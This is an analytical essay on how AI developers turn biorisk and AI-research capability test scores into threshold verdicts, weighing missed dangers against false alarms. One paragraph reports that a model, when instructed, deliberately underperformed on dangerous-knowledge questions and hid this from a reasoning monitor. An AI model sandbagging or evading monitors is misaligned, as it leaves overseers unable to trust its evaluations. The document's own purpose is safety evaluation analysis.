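Requiring all four would miss more than half of the dangerous models. Real tests also overlap. All four of OpenAI's tests for the High threshold in biology involve troubleshooting or practical laboratory knowledge, so a model that does unusually well on one will probably do well on the others. The more the tests overlap, the closer every row comes to the result for a single test, and the less a developer learns by adding another.

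GPT-6 Astra scored above the cutoff on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. The company doesn't present this as the result of a fixed rule. It evidently doesn't require a model to exceed the cutoff on every test to be treated as High, since Astra was below one of them. OpenAI hypothesizes that learning practical laboratory skills is one of the main obstacles for a novice, and it interprets the tests as signs that a model can help with that.

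OpenAI added that further laboratory trials might change the conclusion. Such trials are the right kind of evidence, but the company didn't say what result would be enough to change it. A trial the size of the one by Hong and colleagues could easily find no significant difference even if the model doubled novices' success rate, so that finding alone would be a poor reason to remove safeguards. OpenAI would need to name the largest uplift it could accept and show that the data exclude anything larger.

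OpenAI uses four other tests for the Critical threshold. Astra scored below the cutoff on all of them, and OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical. This reasoning works only if each test measures an ability that an attacker needs. If an expert could work around a model's weakness at predicting protein function, for example, a low score on that test would offer little reassurance.

### The 57 specialists and the weaknesses that outweighed them

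Anthropic, by contrast, declared Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, although the model's mean result was above the 75th percentile of the 57 specialists on both parts of the sequence task. The specialists and the model received biological sequences with measured scores and had to predict the scores of other sequences, then design new ones that would score as high as possible.

Anthropic concluded that the model "matches the top US labor-market performers" on this kind of task. It also found that two newer measures showed the differences between recent models more clearly. One was the median quality of all the designs, instead of the quality of the best one. But Anthropic set no cutoff for either measure.

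The task is a narrow part of a specialist's work. Someone else had already chosen the problem, collected the data and defined success, and the work took a few hours. A team developing a novel weapon would have to do all of that itself and might not learn for months that it had chosen badly. Anthropic considers a high score necessary but not sufficient for CB-2, so the test could rule CB-2 out but can't establish it.

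What decided the verdict was a list of weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying:

- The model recombined published knowledge well but rarely had ideas that reviewers found new.
- It accepted whatever framing the user gave it, so weak questions got weak answers, and it overlooked how errors build up over a long project.
- It almost never invented a citation, but it sometimes misreported what a real paper had found.
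- It gave estimates without any sign of doubt, and plans that ignored limits such as the available space and staff.

These are good reasons to doubt that the model could work alone as a world-leading specialist, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could replace one within a team, which is the criterion in CB-2. A team with recent PhDs from top programmes can check citations and notice when a plan needs more laboratory space than the team has. It would find it harder to supply original ideas or strategic judgement, so the model's weaknesses in those areas are the main evidence that it couldn't replace the specialist.

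In the agriculture team exercise, graders struggled to tell general biologists' work from specialists', and the best non-specialist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. But only two of the five teams were specialists. Even if expertise made no difference, those two would take the top two places one time in ten, so an exercise this small could hardly have shown that specialists still matter. It therefore gives only slight reason to worry about CB-2.

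### How much weight expert judgement deserves

An overall judgement has advantages over a count of passed tests. Experts who use a model for days can notice faults that no test question covers, such as a tendency to reassure users that obstacles don't matter. They can also discount a result when they know the grader is unreliable. Mowshowitz complains that such verdicts come down to "vibes", but says the process leads to good decisions most of the time.

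Experts can be badly wrong about uplift, though, as they were in the laboratory trial. Subject specialists and people with a strong record in forecasting predicted that the models would more than double the share of participants who completed the core sequence, from 12% in the internet group to 27% in the AI group. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Experts had also expected cell culture to be hard for novices without a teacher, yet more than half of the internet group managed it.

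In that case, the experts' errors would have caused a false alarm. Anthropic's reviewers had an easier job in one respect, because they had just used the model they were rating. But they were still estimating how much it would help with a project none of them carried out. The three chemists' ratings also varied widely, and with so few people, a different panel could have given a different impression.

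The choice of instructions can matter as much as the choice of experts. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version without safeguards would come up with dangerous ideas. They found that the model struggled to combine known concepts into novel threats, according to a passage of the system card quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). But they used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge. Their finding is weak evidence about whether the model meets the Critical threshold, which includes help to experts, because an expert would ask better questions.

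### What happens after models pass a cutoff

The strongest objection to overall judgement is that it lets developers set aside any cutoff that a model passes. A test is saturated when nearly all new models score too high for it to distinguish between them. OpenAI suspects that its tests on tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols are saturated. If it had retired them before testing GPT-6 Astra, the model would have passed the cutoff on one test out of two instead of three out of four. That would have made the evidence of danger look much weaker without making the model any safer.

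A test can also stop affecting the verdict before it is saturated. This has happened to the VCT, because every recent model scores far above both companies' cutoffs. SecureBio can still use the test to compare models. It found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the VCT but did worse on two other biology tests, and it saw no step change in biological ability.

OpenAI has begun to change its set of tests. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October, still lists the test on unpublished protocols. It lists no test named for tacit knowledge, though it has one called "Biorisk knowledge". The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests OpenAI used for its High and Critical verdicts from "additional informational assessments". OpenAI had not yet set a cutoff for one of its new exploratory tests, a simulation of laboratory work.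 Trying a test before attaching consequences to it makes sense, but a developer could also keep a test with alarming results in the exploratory group for a long time.

So far, companies have been willing to drop tests they no longer trust, even when the results were reassuring. Astra was far below the cutoffs on both of the tests that OpenAI dropped from its Critical set. Anthropic plans to drop the ten-case biology test, on which Mythos 5.1 was below even the lower level of concern, because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the answers would work.

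A lower score may also mean that a model deliberately did badly on the test, which is called sandbagging. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worries about this because results on the High-level biology tests fell slightly from the previous model. OpenAI had shown that sandbagging was possible with GPT-6 Astra. When told to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, the model lowered its accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it was also told to hide this, a monitor that read its reasoning missed about nine in ten of its deliberate wrong answers. Nobody has shown that GPT-6.2 did anything like this unprompted, and a small drop has many innocent explanations, but the possibility is another reason not to lower a verdict because a score has fallen.

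### The comparisons that Anthropic dropped in AI research

Cutoffs have declined most in usefulness for tests of whether AI can automate AI research. Recent models beat the best human scores on many of Anthropic's automated tests, and the company didn't run them for Mythos 5.1. A model now crosses Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

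On the first part, Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's experience with the model, which didn't seem close to replacing them. On the second, it used an index of model capabilities along with internal measures, many of which it removed from the public version of its risk report. These measures are closer to what people fear than a score on a set of short tasks is. But outsiders can't check the ones Anthropic removed, whereas they could at least compare a test score with a human one.

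Outside evaluators can fill part of the gap. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR was uncertain, but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research. It based the comparison with Fable 5.1 mainly on an interview with a researcher, a questionnaire that Anthropic filled in, and one task. Anthropic could also edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

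A few days before the release of Mythos 5.2's test results, METR had published a fuller assessment using much more internal information. According to Mowshowitz, it estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.2 below the threshold of 2, and Mowshowitz objected, though he had agreed with the company on CB-2. His objection is much stronger here, because 1.9 is technically below the threshold but the estimate is so uncertain that there is a considerable chance the true figure is above it.

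OpenAI reached the opposite verdict on GPT-6.2 Astra the same month, classifying it as the company's first publicly released model at the High level for AI self-improvement. That doesn't mean Astra was the more capable of the two models, because OpenAI's High level requires an effect like giving every researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model could do that without doubling the pace of progress or replacing anyone.

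### Keeping a passed cutoff useful

Developers have to retire tests that are no longer informative, but they can keep the verdict those tests supported. Anthropic treats each more capable model as being at CB-1 because it treated earlier models that way, so retiring an easy test doesn't lower the verdict. OpenAI could adopt the same rule for High and require strong evidence from a laboratory trial before reversing that verdict.

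For thresholds that no model has crossed, a developer needs to set a new cutoff before the old one becomes useless. Anthropic already has suitable measures for CB-2. In one of the exercises with Mythos 5.2, no team's plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the scale leaves plenty of room to measure improvement with a better model. If Anthropic announced now that a score of, for example, 6 would count as a sign of danger, it could still overrule the result later, but it would have to explain why.

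## Which choices rank one error above the other

Every conversion choice can lead to a wrong verdict, but only some treat one error as worse than the other. According to *The scope and force of epistemic risk* (2016), the philosopher Joyce Havstad raised a similar difficulty about inductive risk in general. She worried that if almost every scientific decision carries this risk, pointing it out won't help anyone find the decisions that involve contentious values and urgently need discussion.

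A thought experiment can show, for many choices, whether the facts alone decide them. In it, two evaluators have the same raw results and agree on every fact about the threat, including who the attackers are, what help they already have and how often they can try. One thinks a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, and the other thinks it is a hundred times as bad. A choice ranks one error above the other if this disagreement would lead them to choose differently; otherwise, the facts are enough to decide it.

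### Six choices, sorted

| Choice | The same data, read two ways | Facts that bear on the choice | What remains once the facts are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | GPT-6 Astra solved 90% of Irregular's exercises at least once, but 59% on average | What an attempt costs, whether attackers recognise a success, how many people try | Very little |
| Scoring of refusals | Astra scored 63% or 90% on tacit knowledge, with a cutoff of 80% | Whether attackers can get past refusals, and what the model can do without them | Very little |
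| Averaging over tasks | Mythos 5.1 passed one case in ten, but at least 46% of the checks | Which abilities an attack requires, and which have substitutes | How to weigh tasks that lead to unequal harms |
| Comparison group | GPT-4o scored below virologists, but far above what novices could expect | Whom attackers could ask without the model | Which kind of help should count as dangerous |
| Percentile | GPT-4.5 scored above the virologists' average, but below their 80th percentile | How likely a model with a given score is to be dangerous | How much worse a miss is than a false alarm |
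| Combination rule | Astra scored above the cutoff on three tests out of four | How often each test is wrong, and how much the tests overlap | How much worse a miss is than a false alarm |

If both evaluators agree that an attacker can make 70 attempts and will recognise a success, both should measure the chance of at least one success in 70. The more worried evaluator can set a lower cutoff. Allowing extra attempts would be a clumsy substitute, because it raises the scores of models that succeed rarely but not those of models that never succeed.

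Refusals are similar. Evaluators who agree that attackers can get past refusals should want to know how the model scores without them, and testing a helpful-only version mostly shows this. By counting every refusal as a success, OpenAI resolves any remaining doubt in favour of declaring danger. Its rule therefore ranks one error above the other, but better testing would make the ranking unnecessary.

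Whether to average over tasks depends mostly on which abilities an attack requires, but facts alone can't settle it when the tasks differ in importance, as clinical trials show. In a review of the 2017 book *Exploring Inductive Risk*, Hicks describes a chapter by Stanev about trials that combine death, non-fatal heart attacks and returns to hospital into one outcome. A drug could prevent many heart attacks, cause a few more deaths and still look like a success. Somebody has to decide how many non-fatal heart attacks are as bad as one death, and a danger test that averages over small and large harms requires the same kind of decision.

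Choosing a comparison group also involves a value judgement, but not one about errors. In *The Epistemic Risk in Representation*, Harvard and Winsberg (2022) discuss a trial that compares the drug adalimumab with methotrexate instead of sulfasalazine. They argue that such a choice determines what the trial will show, and that it can be adequate or inadequate for a purpose, which depends on what people value, but not true or false. Likewise, comparing a model with virologists answers a different question from comparing it with what novices can find online. Two evaluators who agree about how bad each error is could still choose different comparison groups, because one cares about any help to novices and the other only about replacing experts. Evaluators therefore settle what counts as a miss when they choose the comparison group, before they decide how bad a miss is.

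The two evaluators would disagree most clearly about which percentile to use as the cutoff. Suppose they agree that a model at the virologists' average has a 5% probability of being dangerous, and one at the 80th percentile a 20% probability. Under the cost rule, the average is the right cutoff if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and the 80th percentile is right if it is 4 times as bad. The choice then depends only on how bad they consider each error, so no further fact about virologists or attackers would help them make it.

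The rule for combining test results also ranks one error above the other. Even if evaluators knew exactly how often each of four tests was wrong, they would still have to decide whether one alarming result is enough for a verdict of danger or whether to require three.

### When the facts are missing

Evaluators rarely have the facts in the third column. Nobody knows how many attempts a future attacker will make, so evaluators have to guess, and a cautious guess has much the same effect as a low cutoff. Without those facts, any of the six choices can rank one error above the other. Research can reduce the role of values in choosing the number of attempts or how to score refusals, but it can't remove values from the choice of percentile.

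*Mitigating epistemic risk* (2021) describes a problem that the philosopher Gabriele Contessa calls precautionary cascades. If everyone along a chain of decisions silently errs on the side of caution, the result can be far more cautious than any of them would endorse.

Suppose five people each make one choice in converting test scores into a verdict, and each thinks a miss is 3 times as bad as a false alarm. If each of them triples the apparent odds of danger to reflect that belief, and the final cutoff is neutral between the two errors, the verdict will weight a miss 3⁵, or 243, times as heavily as a false alarm. Undisclosed optimistic adjustments multiply in the same way.

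In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, using a helpful-only version and comparing the model with the average virologist made a finding of danger more likely, while requiring success in all ten cases of another test made it less likely. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the process as a whole makes such a finding more or less likely. A better approach is to make the factual choices as accurately as possible and apply all the caution through the percentile and the combination rule, where people can see it.

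### Choices made for convenience, comparability or cost

Evaluators make many conversion choices for practical reasons, not because they consider one error worse. They sample eight attempts because more would be expensive, or keep an old scoring method so that they can compare new models with earlier ones. These choices still change how often each error occurs.

Justin Biddle and Rebecca Kukla proposed a vocabulary for such cases in "The Geography of Epistemic Risk" (2017). As Hicks summarises their chapter, they would reserve "inductive risk" for one specific case, and they think most writers on the subject are discussing a broader category, which they call epistemic or phronetic risk. In the definition that Harvard and Winsberg quote, phronetic risks arise in activities that precede or form part of empirical reasoning, and people have to balance them in light of their values and interests.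 Choosing a budget or recruiting a dozen experts fits this description, although neither amounts to accepting a hypothesis. In *On Predicting Recidivism*, Biddle (2020) makes a related argument about the design of machine-learning systems, including those that predict whether offenders will reoffend.

A choice made for comparability can affect the error rates, as in Anthropic's biological sequence task, where the human participants and the model had about the same amount of time. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, estimates that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, noting that the model's allowance of one million tokens would cost about $50, while specialists in this field earn roughly $150 to $250 an hour. Equal time and equal cost are both reasonable bases for comparison. But if a larger budget would have raised the model's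 score, choosing equal time made a miss more likely, even if nobody intended that.

Anthropic says it may skip slow work such as uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. Saving effort this way is sensible on average, but it makes the company more likely to miss an unusually dangerous model among them. Reusing old tests can cause the opposite error, because a model may have memorized the answers and look more capable than it is.

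Some shortcuts in testing make both errors more frequent. A noisy grading program, for example, makes dangerous and harmless models harder to tell apart. Evaluators can improve the grading without deciding which error is worse.

According to Hicks, Biddle and Kukla also complained that the literature attributes these risks to individual researchers' psychology and neglects how institutions create them. The complaint applies well to AI testing, where even the most careful evaluator has to skip something if the release date leaves only a week for tests. Whoever set that date may never have thought about misses and false alarms.

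### What a cutoff implies about the costs

Critics often want to infer a developer's values from its cutoffs. An invented example shows how far that is possible. One model in ten is dangerous, and a developer can choose between two cutoffs for the same test. The low cutoff catches 90% of dangerous models and flags 20% of harmless ones. The high cutoff catches 50% and flags 2%. For every 1,000 models, the results are:

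| Cutoff | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 180 |
| High | 50 | 18 |

The low cutoff prevents 40 misses but adds 162 false alarms. It therefore does less total harm if a miss is more than 162 / 40, or about 4, times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who knows these figures and chooses the high cutoff is acting as if a miss were less bad than that.

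The break-even ratio depends heavily on how common dangerous models are. If q is their share, the ratio is

(1 − q) / q × (0.20 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.45 × (1 − q) / q

| Share of models that are dangerous | The low cutoff costs less if a miss is at least this many times as bad |
|---|---|
| 1% | 45 |
| 5% | 8.6 |
| 10% | 4.1 |
| 20% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 0.45 |

A developer who thinks that 1% of models are dangerous, and that a miss is 40 times as bad as a false alarm, should choose the high cutoff. A developer who thinks that 10% are dangerous, and that a miss is only 3 times as bad, should choose it too. A critic therefore can't infer from the cutoff alone how much worse a developer considers a miss than a false alarm. The critic would also need to know how common the developer thinks dangerous models are and how accurate it believes the test to be.

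Even someone who knows those beliefs can infer only a range. With one model in ten dangerous, the high cutoff is better than flagging nothing if a miss is more than 0.36 times as bad as a false alarm (18 / 50). If the only options were the two cutoffs, flagging nothing and flagging everything, choosing the high cutoff would imply a ratio between 0.36 and about 4, and choosing the low one would imply a ratio between about 4 and 72.

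How a fixed cutoff weighs misses against false alarms also changes as models improve. Suppose a developer adopts the high cutoff when 1% of new models are dangerous and keeps it until 20% are. At 1%, the choice is consistent with thinking a miss 40 times as bad as a false alarm. At 20%, it makes sense only if a miss is less than twice as bad. The cutoff has become much harder to defend, though the developer's values may not have changed.

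### Doubt at CB-1 and doubt at CB-2

Anthropic was unsure whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed either of its two biological and chemical thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. It resolved that doubt differently for each, treating the model as though it had crossed CB-1 but declaring it below CB-2.

The severity of the harm would suggest the opposite: Anthropic should need less evidence to declare CB-2 crossed than CB-1, since CB-2 concerns the more destructive weapons. Suppose a miss at CB-1 is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, so that the right cutoff is a 10% probability. If a miss at CB-2 is ten times as bad as a miss at CB-1, and a false alarm is equally bad at both, the cutoff for CB-2 should fall to about 1.1%.

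Anthropic's practice could be justified if the probability that Mythos 5.1 is at CB-2 is very low, or if a false alarm would be much more burdensome there than at CB-1. Treating another model as dangerous at CB-1 adds little burden, because Anthropic already has the safeguards and applies them to earlier models. But the system card gives no probability for either threshold and no estimate of the burden of a false alarm, so readers can't check whether either justification holds.

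The verdict may well be right. The outside review agreed, on the public evidence, that Mythos 5.1 is unlikely to cross CB-2. But the margin had been shrinking. *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, a set of notes on the June 2026 system card, quotes Anthropic as calling the verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgement than for previous models". In one exercise from that card, teams of general biologists using the model outperformed teams of specialists and did about 72 working days' work in 16 hours.

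*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the structure of the CB-2 threshold favours a verdict of "not crossed". Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people build a novel weapon from start to finish. A developer needs evidence that a model comes close to supporting the whole process to declare the threshold crossed, but can declare it not crossed, without any bad faith, by pointing to one missing or uncertain part.

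Anthropic listed four weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 that it considered disqualifying. Suppose that a dangerous future model had none of them, but reviewers treated any one as disqualifying and had an independent 10% chance of wrongly finding each. They would find at least one, and so miss the dangerous model, about 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴).

In a test of harmful manipulation from the same system card, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test appears saturated and uses simulated targets instead of people. Both are good reasons to doubt the test, but doubt counted against a finding of danger here and in favour of one at CB-1.

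Barnett and Thiergart's proposal to put the burden of proof on developers would remove the inconsistency, but the extra false alarms would do more harm at CB-2, where the safeguards interfere with more research.

### Whether graded safeguards soften the choice

The expanded safeguards that Anthropic applied to Mythos 5.1 despite its CB-2 verdict restrict help with biology research that has both beneficial and harmful uses. An intermediate step like this can greatly reduce the cost of being wrong. Suppose a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and partial safeguards would prevent 70% of the harm from a miss while imposing 20% of the burden of full ones (all invented figures). With only two options, the developer should apply full safeguards when the probability of danger is above 4.8%. With three, the cheapest choices are:

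| Probability that the model is dangerous | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Below 1.4% | No additional safeguards |
| 1.4% to 11.8% | Partial safeguards |
| Above 11.8% | Full safeguards |

Partial safeguards halve the expected loss at a probability of 4.8%, where the choice between no safeguards and full safeguards is hardest. Adding this middle option lowers the stakes of each decision, but the developer must then set two cutoffs instead of one, and both depend on a value judgement about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm.

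These choices can also hide which error a company ranks as worse. Anthropic expanded its safeguards at its own discretion, so outsiders have no published trigger for when it must do so again or may stop. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes to fix this with warning levels below CB-2, each tied to something a company can measure, such as the time people need to complete a task in an uplift trial or how much they have to correct the model. The company would commit to the triggers in advance. Partial evidence would then be a reason to add protection, and the company would have to explain any decision not to.

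This is a good proposal, though it doesn't specify where the levels should be. It would also preserve information that might otherwise be lost. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold once the relevant safeguards are in place. The cost rule supports this, because the verdict then changes little. But if the company later wants to relax those safeguards, it will need a clear record of what the model could do.

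### What false alarms cost

Anthropic's experience with Claude Fable 5 suggests that caution has drawbacks, though developers often describe it as having almost none. The company wrote in August 2026 that it had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch. It expected many false positives but accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. When the safeguards triggered, a weaker model answered instead. Constantin reported that harmless requests triggered them and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

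When the August update cut these switches by about 85%, Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful requests and those with both good and bad uses. If nearly all the removed blocks were mistakes, at least 85 of every 100 biology blocks at launch had stopped harmless requests.

Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. If the verdict that the model is dangerous is a false alarm, sending these questions to the weaker model may delay treatments without making anyone safer.

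Safeguards can also affect work unrelated to the danger. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, although the two are the same model. Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards, which had interrupted tasks with no cyber content. In the company's tests of attacks on its models, every successful attack was against the weaker model that takes over when safeguards trigger, so a false alarm could make a user less secure.

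More precise safeguards make false alarms less harmful, so the cutoff should be lower. If a miss was 4 times as bad as a false alarm and the harm from a false alarm then fell by 85%, a miss would be about 27 times as bad (4 / 0.15). In the example with one dangerous model in ten, the high cutoff would have been just about right before the improvement and clearly wrong afterwards. The harm probably fell by less than 85%, because the remaining blocks affect professional researchers, whose work may matter more than the everyday questions Anthropic unblocked. Still, a developer that wants to be cautious about verdicts should develop filters that block fewer harmless requests.

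### Who bears each error, and who sets the cutoff

A false alarm mostly harms users and, in medicine, also the patients who wait longer for a treatment. The developer loses sales too. A miss could kill people who have never used the model, and the developer would bear only part of that harm.

This gives a developer an incentive to tolerate too many misses. In an invented example, a miss does $2 billion of expected harm, and the developer pays $60 million of it. A false alarm costs $100 million, and the developer loses $30 million of that. A miss is then 20 times as bad as a false alarm for society, but only twice as bad for the developer. If one model in ten is dangerous, society would be better off with the low cutoff and the developer with the high one.

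When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked far more than it needed to. The company says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months, and blocking biology let it serve everyone else sooner. That may have been the best option available, but biologists, who lost the most from it, had no say in the decision.

In *Epistemic risk paternalism*, John (2019) uses the term "epistemic risk misalignment" for cases where scientists settle such risks using values that their audience doesn't share. For example, families at risk from an attack may want more caution than a company applies, and a researcher with an urgent project may want less.

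For now, developers set most of the cutoffs and can revise them. In 2026 Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons, broadening one part of the novel weapons definition and narrowing another. According to *CB Threat Models*, the version used in April covered damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The current policy also includes events comparable to COVID-19, which brings more models within its scope, but it requires a model to substitute for rare experts, which excludes others. Without an estimate of how many models each change affects, outsiders can't say whether the new threshold makes misses more likely overall.

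The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has described an emerging consensus on a core biosafety threshold, based on discussions among its member firms and the wider biosafety community. A shared threshold makes it harder for one company to gain an advantage by being less cautious. But each firm loses sales from false alarms and bears only part of the harm from a miss, so the firms could agree on a cutoff that suits them better than it suits the public.

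Independent assessors could check the facts behind a verdict. The outside review of Mythos 5.1 criticised Anthropic for disclosing no third-party assessment of the model's biological and chemical risks, although the company had sought one for automated AI research. It recommends that assessors see all the non-public data behind the verdict and publish their own conclusions. They could find that a budget was too small or that three chemists were too few. But they would have no special authority to decide how many blocked research projects are worth accepting to avoid one missed danger. A legislature or regulator could set that ratio, and evaluators could then work out the cutoff from it.
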